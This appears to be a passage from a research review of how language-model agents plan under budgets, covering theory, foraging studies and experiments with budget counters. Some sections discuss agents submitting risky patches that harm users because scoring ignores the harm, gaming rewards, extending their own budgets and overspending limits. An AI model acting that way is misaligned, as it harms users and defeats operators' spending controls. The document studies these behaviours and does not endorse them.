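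The game also can't reveal excessive caution, because silver is both the safer coin and the better one on average. A model that always avoids risk would look like a perfect planner in the ten-round version. This could happen with real models. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates risk that all participants share from risk that depends on a model's own capacity to absorb losses. Gemini's choices hardly changed with either, which suggests a fixed habit of caution. To detect the caution the theory predicts, an experiment would need to offer a safe option with a lower average reward, as in the assistant example, and vary the budget and the time left.

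### Gambling to reach a target

A player can have good reason to gamble even when nobody else pays for the losses. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who needs a fixed sum and can only make bets that lose more often than they win. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) recounts their proof that the best strategy is bold play, which means always staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

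Suppose the gambler has $25, needs $100, and wins each even-money bet 45% of the time. Bold play requires two wins in a row, which happens about 20% of the time. A gambler who stakes $1 at a time succeeds about once in 3.5 million attempts, because over so many bets losses almost always outnumber wins. If the bets were favorable, the cautious strategy would be better.

The gambler in this example never loses more than the stake. Bold betting makes sense because of the target, since finishing with $99 is worth no more to this gambler than finishing with nothing. An agent graded only pass or fail is in a similar position. If its careful methods can no longer finish the task within the budget, trying a long shot can't lower its score.

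Even so, the largest bet available isn't always the best long shot. Schweinsberg describes how bold play can be a mistake when bets are capped. Suppose a gambler has $49, needs $100 and can stake at most $30. If the gambler stakes $30 and loses, three straight wins bring the remaining $19 to only $98. Staking $29 leaves $20 after a loss, and three straight wins then bring it to exactly $100. When wins are rare enough, staking $29 gives the better chance of reaching $100.

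### The energy-budget rule in animals

Biologists have tested a related prediction, the energy-budget rule, for more than 40 years. A small bird in winter must store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. Suppose it can feed at two places that provide the same amount of food on average, but one is steady and the other varies. The rule predicts that the bird will choose the steady place if it expects to have enough energy by dusk, and the variable one if it expects to fall short.

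Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, go through the derivation. If the bird needs *R* units of energy, expects to have *μ*, and faces a standard deviation of *σ*, then

chance of survival = 1 − Φ((*R* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a bird that needs 100 units, the rule makes a large difference:

| Expected energy at dusk | Survival with a standard deviation of 5 | Survival with a standard deviation of 20 |
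|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2% | 31% |
| 110 | 98% | 69% |

The first experiments, on small birds called yellow-eyed juncos, supported the theory. The birds preferred the steady option when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it, according to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021). Most later studies did not find this switch. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found it. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* (Andrews, Nettle and colleagues, 2018) also describes the support as weak.

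Some animals do the opposite of what the rule predicts. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice chose steady and variable sugar rewards equally often, while mice deprived of food or water avoided the variable option. Other results partly fit the rule. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risky food patches when travel between patches was short, but had no preference when it was long, which made food harder to get.

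Lim and colleagues defend a weaker version of the rule. With their threshold of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.33, an animal that expects 1.1 has about a 62% chance of surviving if it chooses the variable option and is certain to survive if it chooses the steady one. At an expected 2.3, it survives almost always with either. The choice therefore hardly matters far from the threshold, and a failure to follow the rule there is weak evidence against it. Houston and Rosenström add that low reserves do not always make gambling the best choice. They also point out that the rule never predicts that an animal will leave the variable option after a bad result, since the loss only increases its need for a lucky one, yet monkeys and people often switch after losing.

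Risk preferences may also have causes unrelated to survival. De Agrò and colleagues let ants choose between a steady sugar solution and one that alternated between weak and strong, with the same average. Of 64 ants, 58 chose the steady one. Even when the alternating source was sweeter on average, 48 of 64 chose the steady one. The preference disappeared when the two sources had the same average on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly how animals perceive amounts. The ants seemed to avoid the alternating source because it tasted worse to them, rather than to guard against starvation.

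Animals often depart from a rule derived from their own survival, so we can't assume that language models follow a similar rule just because it would raise their score.

### When changing the rewards helps

In the survival model, an operator cannot discourage the assistant's extreme answer by raising the penalty for a very dissatisfied user. With a budget of 10, penalties of 100 and 1,000 both count as 10.

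The operator can instead make a safe alternative more attractive. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this can always rule out a given bad outcome if the agent has a safe action that shares no possible outcomes with the harmful one. Asking for more detail meets this condition because it always leaves the user neutral, which the extreme answer never does. If the operator raises the reward for a neutral user from 1 to more than 9, an assistant with one exchange left and a budget of 10 will ask for more detail. The operator can limit the extra reward to low budgets so that the assistant doesn't ask needless questions when its budget is higher.

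The moderate answer doesn't meet this condition, because it can also produce a satisfied user. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that, if the assistant couldn't ask for detail, no change of rewards could keep it from risking the worst outcome. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, because giving the assistant a positive reward for a dissatisfied user would make the moderate answer the best one. But no operator would want to reward an assistant for that, so the problem remains in practice.

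The result assumes that the operator sees outcomes but not actions. An operator who can see what the agent is about to do can block a harmful action directly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that their theory covers only a single resource, known odds and a perfectly rational agent, and that it leaves out learning. They also warn that new rewards may have side effects, such as agents finding unintended ways to collect them.

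### From money to tokens

The survival model suits agents that can earn back what they lose, such as trading agents or simulated characters that can run out of energy. An agent with a cap on tokens or tool calls can't rebuild its budget the way the assistant did by asking safe questions.

A token cap can still produce caution if the agent can't be sure how many tokens an action will use and running out cancels all credit. Suppose a coding agent has a fix worth 6 points. Running the full test suite would raise that to 7 on average, but there is a 20% chance that the test log will use up the remaining tokens and leave the agent with nothing. Running the tests is then worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 points, so the agent does better to submit the fix untested. This protects its budget but gives the user riskier code. If the operator gave credit for the last saved version, the agent would run the tests.

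Limited liability applies less directly to token caps. In the survival model, the budget and the score are the same quantity, so an agent with an empty budget can't lose anything more. Under a token cap they are separate, so an agent can run out of tokens and still receive a large penalty. Harm is irrelevant to the agent's choices only if the scoring leaves it out.

Suppose a coding agent can repair a fault in two ways, and submitting either repair ends the task. A careful fix needs five calls and works 90% of the time. An unreviewed patch needs one call and works 30% of the time, but another 20% of the time it breaks something. The user gains 1 point from a working repair and loses 5 if the patch breaks something, but the agent is scored only on whether the repair works.

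With five calls left, the agent and the user both prefer the careful fix. With four, the agent can't complete it. The agent can expect 0.3 points from the patch and none from stopping, so it submits the patch. The user would rather it stopped, because the patch is worth 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7 points to them. The agent's preferences haven't changed, but the cap has removed the option they both preferred, and they disagree about the remaining two.

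Here, unlike in the survival model, a penalty can work. If the agent loses more than 1.5 points whenever its patch breaks something, submitting the patch has a negative expected score, so the agent stops. But many graders give 1 for success and 0 for anything else. If the score can't fall below zero, the penalty has no effect and the agent goes back to submitting the patch. The lower limit on the score therefore has the same effect as an empty budget in the survival model. The operator can then reward the safe alternative, which also worked for the assistant. Giving the agent between 0.3 and 0.9 points for stopping and reporting that the fault remains would make it stop with four calls left but still choose the careful fix with five.

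## Experiments that show agents a budget counter

The budgeted decision process assumes that an agent always has access to its remaining budget. A language model has this information only if it keeps count itself or its operator supplies the figure, most simply through a budget counter. In one of two studies of counters, web-search agents answered more questions correctly with a counter than without one under the same cap. In the other, the counter didn't change how coding agents worked.

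### Web-search agents with a counter

Liu and colleagues gave web-search agents one tool for running searches and another for opening web pages. Each tool had a hard cap, usually 100 uses per question, and a run ended when the agent answered or reached either cap. The plain agent couldn't see the caps. A second version had a counter, Budget Tracker, that listed the uses spent and remaining for each tool after every tool result.

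The questions came from three collections. BrowseComp contains questions whose answers take persistent searching to find, BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart, and HLE-Search contains 200 difficult exam questions that require a search. The percentages of correct answers, without and then with the counter, were as follows:

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 → 14.6 | 31.5 → 32.9 | 20.5 → 21.8 |
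| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 → 10.7 | 26.5 → 28.7 | 14.7 → 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 29.1 → 31.1 | 20.5 → 23.0 |

Agents did better with the counter in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Each figure is an average of three runs, and several gains are about as large as the variation between runs, so the fact that all nine are positive is better evidence than any single gain.

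Better rationing can't explain the gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, because none of its runs without the counter reached the cap of 100. These runs ended with most of the budget unused, when the agent concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck. If the counter itself helped here, it probably reduced early stopping by showing the agent that it had enough budget left to keep looking.

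### Searching under tighter caps

Liu and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp with smaller caps:

| Cap per tool | Counter | Searches | Pages opened | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

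The rows without a counter match what we would expect if the cap only cut runs short. Without a cap, the agent makes about 14 searches per run on average. A cap of 30 interrupts about 9% of runs, so the average number of searches barely changes, while a cap of 10 interrupts many more. The agent couldn't see its budget in these runs, though Liu and colleagues describe its behavior as a rigid strategy that ignores the budget.

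The last row is better evidence of a changed strategy, because the mix of actions changed as well as the score. With the same cap of 10, the agent with the counter opened nearly twice as many pages as the plain agent. It opened about 13 pages per 100 searches, compared with 8 for the plain agent under that cap and 10 for the plain agent with a cap of 100.

However, under the cap of 10, the agent spent more with the counter (6.8 cents per question) than without it (5.2 cents). The 31% cost reduction that the researchers attribute to the counter comes from comparing the agent with a counter and a cap of 10 to the plain agent with a cap of 100.

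A smaller test on 114 customer-service tasks, with one cap on all tool calls combined, provides clearer evidence of economizing. With a cap of 10 calls, the counter reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 6.29 calls to 5.38 and raised its success rate from 47.8% to 55.5%. With a cap of 50, which the agent seems never to have reached without the counter, it averaged slightly more calls with the counter (6.82) than without it (6.59), and its success rate rose from 59.0% to 63.2%.

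### The advice that came with the counter

These changes may not be a response to the numbers on the counter, because Liu and colleagues also told the agent how to spend its budget:

| Share of budget remaining | Advice |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | Send three to five varied queries at once and open up to two or three pages |
| 30% to 70% | Send two or three refined queries and open one or two pages |
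| 10% to 30% | Send one focused query and open at most one page |
| Under 10% | Avoid the depleted tool and make one cheap call only if it is essential |

Each query counted as one use, so an agent with a cap of 10 that followed this advice could use half its searches in the first step. This front-loading would only show that the agent was following instructions. Exploring widely and then narrowing is also roughly what a good planner would do, so good results could reflect the researchers' planning rather than the model's.

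The same difficulty affects their case studies, which compare single runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro. BrowseComp questions typically give many clues to one obscure answer. With a large budget, the plain agent immediately searched for pages that matched narrow conditions and failed. The agent with the counter noted that it had plenty of budget, started with one specific keyword, and then widened its queries. With a small budget, the plain agent tried to search exhaustively and ran out of budget. The agent with the counter wrote fewer, more precise queries and found the answer.

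The search plans did differ, and the agent referred to its budget in its written reasoning. But the advice was to search broadly when the budget was high and precisely when it was low. Liu and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations and don't report how often such changes occurred. They also didn't test either the counter or the advice on its own.

### How BATS decides whether to continue

Liu and colleagues built a larger system, BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), which uses the remaining budget to decide whether to continue a line of search. It begins by sorting the clues in a question. Suppose the question asks for a chemist born in 1921 who once judged a local flower show. BATS searches by profession and birth year first, because those clues can produce a list of candidates. The flower show is useful mainly for checking a candidate, and starting there could use up the budget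 without finding anyone. BATS also keeps a checklist of what it has tried, what failed, and how many calls each step used.

When the agent proposes an answer, a checking step compares it with every condition in the question and marks each one as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. It then makes one of three decisions:

| Decision | When BATS makes it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
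| Success | The answer satisfies every condition | BATS saves the answer and starts a new attempt with the remaining budget |
| Continue | A few conditions remain unverified, the approach is sound, and the budget can cover a correction | The agent goes on with the same plan |
| Pivot | The approach has a basic flaw, searches keep failing, or the budget is too small to rescue the plan | The agent starts a different plan, with a summary of what it has learned |

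Standard BATS stops only when it has used up one of its two allowances, and another model then picks the best of the verified answers. This makes sense under a hard cap, where leftover calls are worth nothing, but it is expensive. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and caps of 100, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent. It made 87 searches per question instead of 14 and spent about $1.10 instead of 10 cents. A version that stopped at the first verified answer scored 18.7%.

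Removing the checking step lowered the score of the early-stopping version of BATS from 18.7% to 15.4%, and removing the planning step lowered it to 17.0%. These results suggest that both steps help. They don't show that either step works better with budget information, because the researchers didn't test a version of BATS that kept both steps but left out the remaining budget.

### Coding agents that ignored the counter

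Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The article concludes that agents need outside spending controls, and Ramp has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells spending-control software to companies.

The main agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and fixed bugs in real software projects, using tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each task started with a budget of 50,000 tokens. When those ran out, the task ended incomplete unless the run received approval to use more tokens. A counter in the agent's prompt showed how many tokens it had used and had left. The prompt also included a warning that exceeding the budget would stop the run and fail the task.

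Ramp found that no agent mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages from several families of models. An agent could react to a counter without mentioning it, but Ramp also found no meaningful change in success rates, average spending or the number of turns. The article gives no figures for these measures, so readers can't tell how large a change Ramp could have missed. Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, and again saw no change.

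The agent also had a tool for requesting more budget, which it never used in over 5,000 turns. This is stronger evidence that it wasn't paying attention to its budget than its silence about the counter. The prompt warned that running out meant failing the task, so an agent that was paying attention and running short had good reason to ask for more.

Finally, Ramp made the agent choose between getting more budget and ending its work each time it reached the limit. When more budget was the default, the agent chose it 97% of the time. When the prompt presented the two options neutrally, this fell to 79%, so the wording affected many of the decisions.

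The high approval rates are weaker evidence of poor judgment than they seem. The agent lost nothing by approving more budget, while stopping would end a task it had been told to finish. An agent that plans well would continue as long as it had any chance of success. Ramp acknowledges that the agent had no real incentive to stop. The test shows that an agent will extend its own budget when extensions are free, but not whether it can judge when an extension is worth the money.

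### A separate model to approve spending

Ramp then gave the decision to a separate model, the controller. When the coding agent reached its limit, it paused, and the controller received a summary of the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run. The summary left out the coding agent's assessment of its own progress.

The researchers scored an approval as 1 if the coding agent went on to succeed and 0 if it failed, and every denial as ½. The controller should therefore approve whenever the chance of success is above 50%. They tested six controllers on 100 paused tasks, half of which would succeed with more budget, so always approving would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. In the last two columns, the controller also saw a short recommendation from "a colleague".

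| Controller | Summary only | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56 | 98 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 84 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 100 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 98 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 64 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67 | 90 | 34 |

With 100 tasks, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60, so only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly did better than chance from the summary alone. Ramp's figures imply that the other four approved between 53% and 59% of the time, although Ramp writes that they approved in almost every case. They did poorly because they could hardly tell promising work from hopeless work.

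When the prompt gave the true chance of success for each task, all six controllers made every decision correctly. They could do the arithmetic, but most could not estimate the probability it required. Most also relied heavily on the recommendation. In one task that would have succeeded, Opus 4.7 followed wrong advice to stop, while Opus 4.6 approved because a patch already existed and only needed testing.

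These results give limited support to Ramp's proposal to separate the two roles. A controller can refuse money that a coding agent would always grant itself, but four of the six controllers were only about as accurate as a coin toss. The article also doesn't report how accurate the coding agent's own decisions would have been on the same 100 tasks under the same scoring rule.

### Prices and remaining searches

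Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested a counter that came with a price instead of a spending plan. A model answered a series of 500 questions about people, places and other named things, deciding for each whether to search the web. The prompt stated an imaginary total budget of $10,000 and a price per search. At $50 per search, for instance, the model could afford to search for 200 of the questions.

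Every prompt also gave the number of questions answered and searches made so far. One version added the number of searches remaining, while the other left the model to work it out. The budget was advisory, because nothing stopped a model from exceeding it. Afterward, the researchers counted only the benefit of searches within the limit.

When the prompt showed how many searches remained, most models searched less as the price per search rose, but they still exceeded the limit. They weren't just miscounting, because they kept searching after the prompt showed that no searches remained. Of six open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the limit, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 3.2 and Mistral Small 3.1 hardly reacted to the price. Gemma 3 and another version of Qwen3 often overspent even when a search cost more than $50.

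When the prompt didn't state how many more purchases the budget allowed, every model failed to control its spending. The models could have calculated this number by subtracting what they had spent from $10,000 and dividing the rest by the price. Giving them the number therefore helped, but not enough to keep them within the budget.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models saved their searches for the questions that would benefit most. The models did this poorly, and their choices got worse as the limit rose. Only searches within the limit counted, so a model that overspent had in effect used its whole allowance on the earlier questions. This looks like front-loading, but the model may have searched at a steady rate without planning for the end.

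### Later repeats and sweeps

Later experiments have mostly not found a reliable benefit from counters in models without special training, though the models were fairly small. Nabi and colleagues tested very tight caps further after announcing one seemed to help by 7.4 percentage points in an early test. In a larger follow-up, with a cap that covered about one attempt, agents told about the cap did 4.2 points worse than agents given a neutral sentence (95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 0.2 points worse). In two small tests, the success rate was 56.5% when the announcement included advice to plan and stay within the budget, and 54.3% when it included a warning that exceeding the budget would end the attempt, compared with 57.9% for the announcement alone.

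Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, adapted Budget Tracker and its advice for agents that answer questions about large collections of code. The agents ran on two 8-billion-parameter models and had a budget of 29 tool calls. The researchers wanted to reduce unnecessary exploration. In one example, an answer forced after three calls scored higher than the answer the agent gave after 26 more. They describe Budget Tracker and another method that needs no training as either ineffective or resource-intensive for this kind of task. This doesn't directly contradict the web-search results, because a counter that leads an agent to keep looking could help it find obscure answers but make it waste calls on easier questions.

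Small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, also struggled to finish within a budget even though they could see how much remained at every turn (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*). The models improved substantially after training.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) includes larger models and reports what they bought as well as how much they spent. On 72 questions that cheap sources could answer, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini all spent more as the budget rose from 90 to 240 and 480 units. Sonnet and Gemini averaged more than 90 units under the smallest budget, so that budget can't have been a strict cutoff. With the largest budget, Gemini bought expensive research for 19.4% of these questions, although none of them needed it. On 115 other questions that did need expensive research, GPT-5.4 almost never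 bought it, even when it could afford to. It did so for none of them under the smallest budget and 3 under the largest.

Benchmarks that vary only an enforced cap mostly measure the effect of cutting agents off. In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek V4-Flash searched a large database. It was told its cap at the start and warned after using about 80% of it. With a cap of 10 calls, the agent ran out before choosing to answer on 118 of 258 questions. With a cap of 30, this happened on 11, and raising the cap further brought no measurable gain.

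The agent could still answer after its calls ran out, so it lost nothing by using all of them on those 118 questions. Using them all doesn't show that it ignored its cap. The sweep also had no runs with the caps hidden, so it can't show whether the agent changed its strategy.

*SceneActBench* (2026) can't show this either because, like *TestEvo-Bench*, it rescored saved runs. It scored them as if they had ended after 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points between the smallest and largest limits, and the ranking of the agents changed as the limit increased.

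A cap can also be too loose to have any effect. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) limited how many reasoning tokens Claude Opus 5 could use per request when writing control programs for robots. The model's behavior was indistinguishable under limits of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens because it typically used only about 400 per turn. A comparison like this doesn't show how the model would respond to scarcity.

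### Why the results conflict

The kind of task can't fully explain the conflict between the two main studies, because Liu and colleagues' coding experiment used the same benchmark and agent software (mini-swe-agent) as Ramp. The counter produced a large gain under a cap of 50 calls, as described earlier, and a smaller one of 7 points under a cap of 70 (from 63.0% to 70.0% of problems solved). Coding agents can therefore benefit from a counter, at least when it comes with advice.

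The two experiments capped different resources. An agent knows that its next command will use one call, but it can't know how many tokens a test log will contain. Lin, Wang and colleagues found in *BAGEN* (2026) that agents that are good at a task aren't necessarily good at predicting how much more of their budget it will use. Nabi and colleagues suggest that a counter might therefore help more with calls than with tokens, and they propose repeating their experiment with a cap on turns. None of these studies compared a counter's effect on calls and tokens while holding everything else constant. A countable unit isn't enough by itself to prevent overspending, because Wu and colleagues found that agents still overspent with one.

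Another plausible explanation is that Liu and colleagues told their agents what to do at each level of the budget, while Ramp showed the numbers and warned of the consequences. Nabi and colleagues partly tested this by adding a general instruction to plan, which brought no gain, but that is much weaker advice than a recommended number of queries for each stage. Their neutral sentence did help, which suggests that some of the gain in the other coding experiment could have come from adding text of any kind.

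The experiments also used different models. The gains in coding came with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, while the main agent that ignored its counter ran on GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues tested differences between models most directly. They gave several models the same questions, prices and counts, and the models reacted very differently. The choice of model is therefore a credible explanation, but their test used single decisions about web searches and an unenforced budget. Researchers could settle the matter for coding agents by running both models on SWE-bench Verified with caps on calls and on tokens. Each cap would need four versions of the prompt, with the counter alone, the advice alone, both, or neutral text of the same length.

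## Experiments that make one budget cover several problems or tools

In most of the counter experiments, each question had its own budget, so an agent couldn't save calls from one question for another. Hoarding and front-loading are easier to detect when several problems share a budget, because a call used on one problem is no longer available for the others. A good planner then uses each call where it helps most, and saves one only while a better use is likely to come. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this rule for tokens, in which every question must meet the same minimum expected gain per token, and the model abandons questions that would take too many tokens to meet it.

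### Six problems on one budget

*R³-Bench* gives a model six problems at once in mathematics, competitive programming or abstract reasoning. Three are easy, two are medium and one is hard, judged by how much models usually write when solving them. The model doesn't see these labels, and the problems come in random order.

In one setting, the model writes a single reply, and the cap applies to the tokens it writes. In the other, an agent works at a command line, and the cap applies to commands that compute something, such as running a program. Reading files, saving answers and the model's own reasoning don't count toward it. The prompt includes the cap in both settings, and the agent also has a budget counter. The reply ends when the tokens run out, but an agent that runs out of commands can still submit the answers it has. Each correct answer earns one point, so running out affects only the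 unfinished problems.

To set the caps, the researchers ran each model on whole contests without a limit and averaged what it used. The cap was 20% of that average under strong pressure and 80% under moderate pressure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, had caps of 7 and 28 commands in coding, which implies that it used about 35 without a limit. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning mode off, had only 36 tokens for six abstract problems under strong pressure. Claude Opus 4.8 had only one command for six mathematics problems, but still solved 4.46 of them on average because its reasoning did not count toward the cap.

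The researchers then estimated the best possible allocation. They ran each problem alone at five budget levels, from 5% to 80% of the model's average use for a whole contest, with five attempts at each level. For each contest, a program tried all 46,656 ways of giving each problem one of these levels or nothing, and picked the combination that fit the total budget and had the most expected correct answers. When the budget was tight, the program might give 10% to one problem, 5% to each of two others, and nothing to the remaining three.

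This best allocation beat the models' actual scores in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. When models wrote a single reply, the average difference was 1.16 correct answers out of six. The difference varied widely among the agents. Under strong pressure, Opus 4.8 matched the best allocation in mathematics, while GPT-5.5 solved 1.80 abstract problems when the best allocation would have yielded 4.92.

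Bad planning doesn't account for all of the difference. The program knows from earlier attempts which problems the model can solve, while the model has to guess. Each success rate also comes from only five attempts, so choosing the levels with the highest rates favors levels that did well by chance. The reported figures are also approximate. With a token cap under strong pressure, the procedure allows enough tokens for at most four problems, but three of the reported best scores are above 4, the highest being 4.30.

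The length of the prompt probably explains little of the difference. Two of the models were also tested with all six problems in the prompt but only one to solve, and a generous budget. They did 1.1 percentage points worse on average than when they saw that problem alone.

### Do early problems take too much?

Since the order was random, the first and last problems were equally hard on average. Yet when answering in a single reply, all six models were less accurate on the last problem than on the first, under both levels of pressure. The first problem took 20.5% to 52.9% of a model's output under strong pressure and 16.9% to 23.5% under moderate pressure, compared with an equal share of 16.7%.

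A rough calculation suggests that this front-loading is more a habit of working in list order than a response to the tight budget. Suppose a model usually spends a sixth of its output on each problem and works through the list at its usual pace until the cap stops it. Under moderate pressure, the first problem would take about 21% of the budget (16.7 ÷ 80), which is within the observed range. Under strong pressure, it would take up to 83% (16.7 ÷ 20), or somewhat less because problems vary in length. The observed shares are much lower, so the models seem to have shortened their work on the first problem when the budget was tight, though not enough to reach the later ones.

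That habit is expensive when the hard problems come first. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, gave models three mathematics problems with a shared token cap that ended the reply. The models saw all three problems, knew the cap and had instructions on allocating it. They had to answer in the given order but could skip. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of three, for the same problems in two orders:

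| Model | 1,024 tokens, easy first | 1,024 tokens, hard first | 512 tokens, easy first | 512 tokens, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 1.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.53 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

A model that skipped problems that needed too many tokens would score about the same in both orders. A version of the small Qwen model that Zhao and colleagues trained to predict token use and skip problems came close, scoring 1.08 and 0.93 under the 512-token cap. The untrained models lost about 70% of their score under that cap when the hard problems came first. This shows they didn't save tokens for the easier problems, but a model that ignored its budget altogether would produce the same pattern.

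The effect of a shared budget also depends on the number of problems. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) compared seven models' exam scores under one shared budget with their scores when each question had an equal budget of its own. With five questions, four of the seven models did better with the shared budget, and the average gain was 2.6 points. With 20 questions, all seven did worse, by 5.0 points on average. The researchers suggest that front-loading the budget can help on a short exam because the model can finish a few questions with confidence, but that it leaves too many questions unanswered on a long one. They also note that separate prompts stop the questions from interfering with one another, which could explain part of the loss.

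*R³-Bench* makes a similar comparison but overstates how well an equal split performs, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 25 attempts succeeded within a sixth of the budget. By this measure, an equal split beat several models' own allocations under moderate pressure (three models according to the abstract, four according to the results section).

Runs in which the researchers intervened give better evidence that concentrating on a few problems hurts. The software refused a second command on any problem until the agent had used at least one on each of the others. Under strong pressure, this rule raised coding scores for all three models tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.60 to 4.10 correct answers, GLM-5.2 from 2.02 to 2.92, and Hy-3 from 1.00 to 1.56. The budget was the same, so without the rule these agents had been using commands on some problems that would have raised their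 scores more on others. In mathematics and abstract reasoning the rule had mixed effects, and Hy-3's score on abstract problems fell from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers attribute this difference to how much more an agent can learn from one quick test of a program than from one of a half-finished proof or puzzle.

An agent can use its whole budget on one problem even when it knows the cap. In one run, an agent running on DeepSeek-Chat had ten commands for six coding problems. It wrote, "I have 10 counted steps. Let me start with Problem C." It then used all ten on Problem C: five to write and rewrite the program, three to repair errors, one to compile it and one to test it. The program was wrong, and the agent scored zero, even though Problem C was in the easy group. When the same model worked on one problem at a time, it had solved four of the other five with two commands each. Each error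 seemed to need just one more repair, and the agent never considered whether its next command would be more useful on another problem.

### Changing course during a run

A good planner would have reconsidered Problem C after the first few failures. Ten people read all 18,000 runs to find out how often agents change strategy in this way. They counted a change only if the agent had adopted one approach, saw something new, and then revised its target, method or use of the budget. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 did this in 38.5% to 63.4% of their command-line runs, while GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did.

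These rates don't measure the effect of the cap, because an agent without a cap may also change its approach after a failed test. The zeros may be too low, because annotators needed an exact quotation from the run, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, which left less text to quote. An agent with two commands for six problems also has little chance to try something, learn from it and change its approach. Only one person read each run, so there is no measure of how often annotators would have disagreed.

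The annotators also recorded why agents missed problems that the best allocation would have funded. The most common cause for each model was as follows:

| Model | Strong pressure | Moderate pressure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Faulty or incomplete submission (27%) | Stopped after partial progress (67%) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Started too late (40%) | Started too late (43%) |
| GLM-5.2 | Budget went to other problems (42%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
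| Hy-3 | Budget went to other problems (95%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Budget went to other problems (66%) | Stopped after partial progress (55%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Budget went to other problems (59%) | Four causes tied (25% each) |

With a tight budget, most of these agents spent too much on the wrong problems, while with a looser one they more often gave up on problems they could have solved. The second category covers any problem that an agent started but did not answer, whether or not it had budget left, so the pattern may not be hoarding even though it resembles it.

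### When to build a reusable tool

*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests a decision in which an agent can benefit from waiting. The agent faces 60 tasks of eight types, one at a time, and can build at most three tools. A tool earns a point for the current task and for every later task of the same type. The agent always sees how many tools it can still build, but has to learn which types are common. Three types make up about 85% of the tasks, so a tool for a rare type wastes a third of the budget.

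Wang and Xu presented the same sequences in four versions. In the abstract version, the tasks are colored balls, and the agent chooses to keep a color or pass. In the second, the tasks are numerical problems, and the agent claims a type without writing any code. In the third, it must write code to claim a type, but gets the points whether or not the code works. In the last, it builds real scripts, which earn points only if they give correct answers. The table shows the share of tools that each model built the first time it saw a type:

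| Model | Colored balls | Numerical problems | Code required | Working script required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models usually waited to see a color again before keeping it. Three of them stopped waiting when they had to write code, and the fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped when the code had to work. The numerical problems can't explain the change, because the models still waited in the second version. In the abstract version, Opus wrote about how often colors recurred and how many draws were left. With real scripts, it simply announced a script for the first problem, and in one run it didn't mention the budget until it had one script left.

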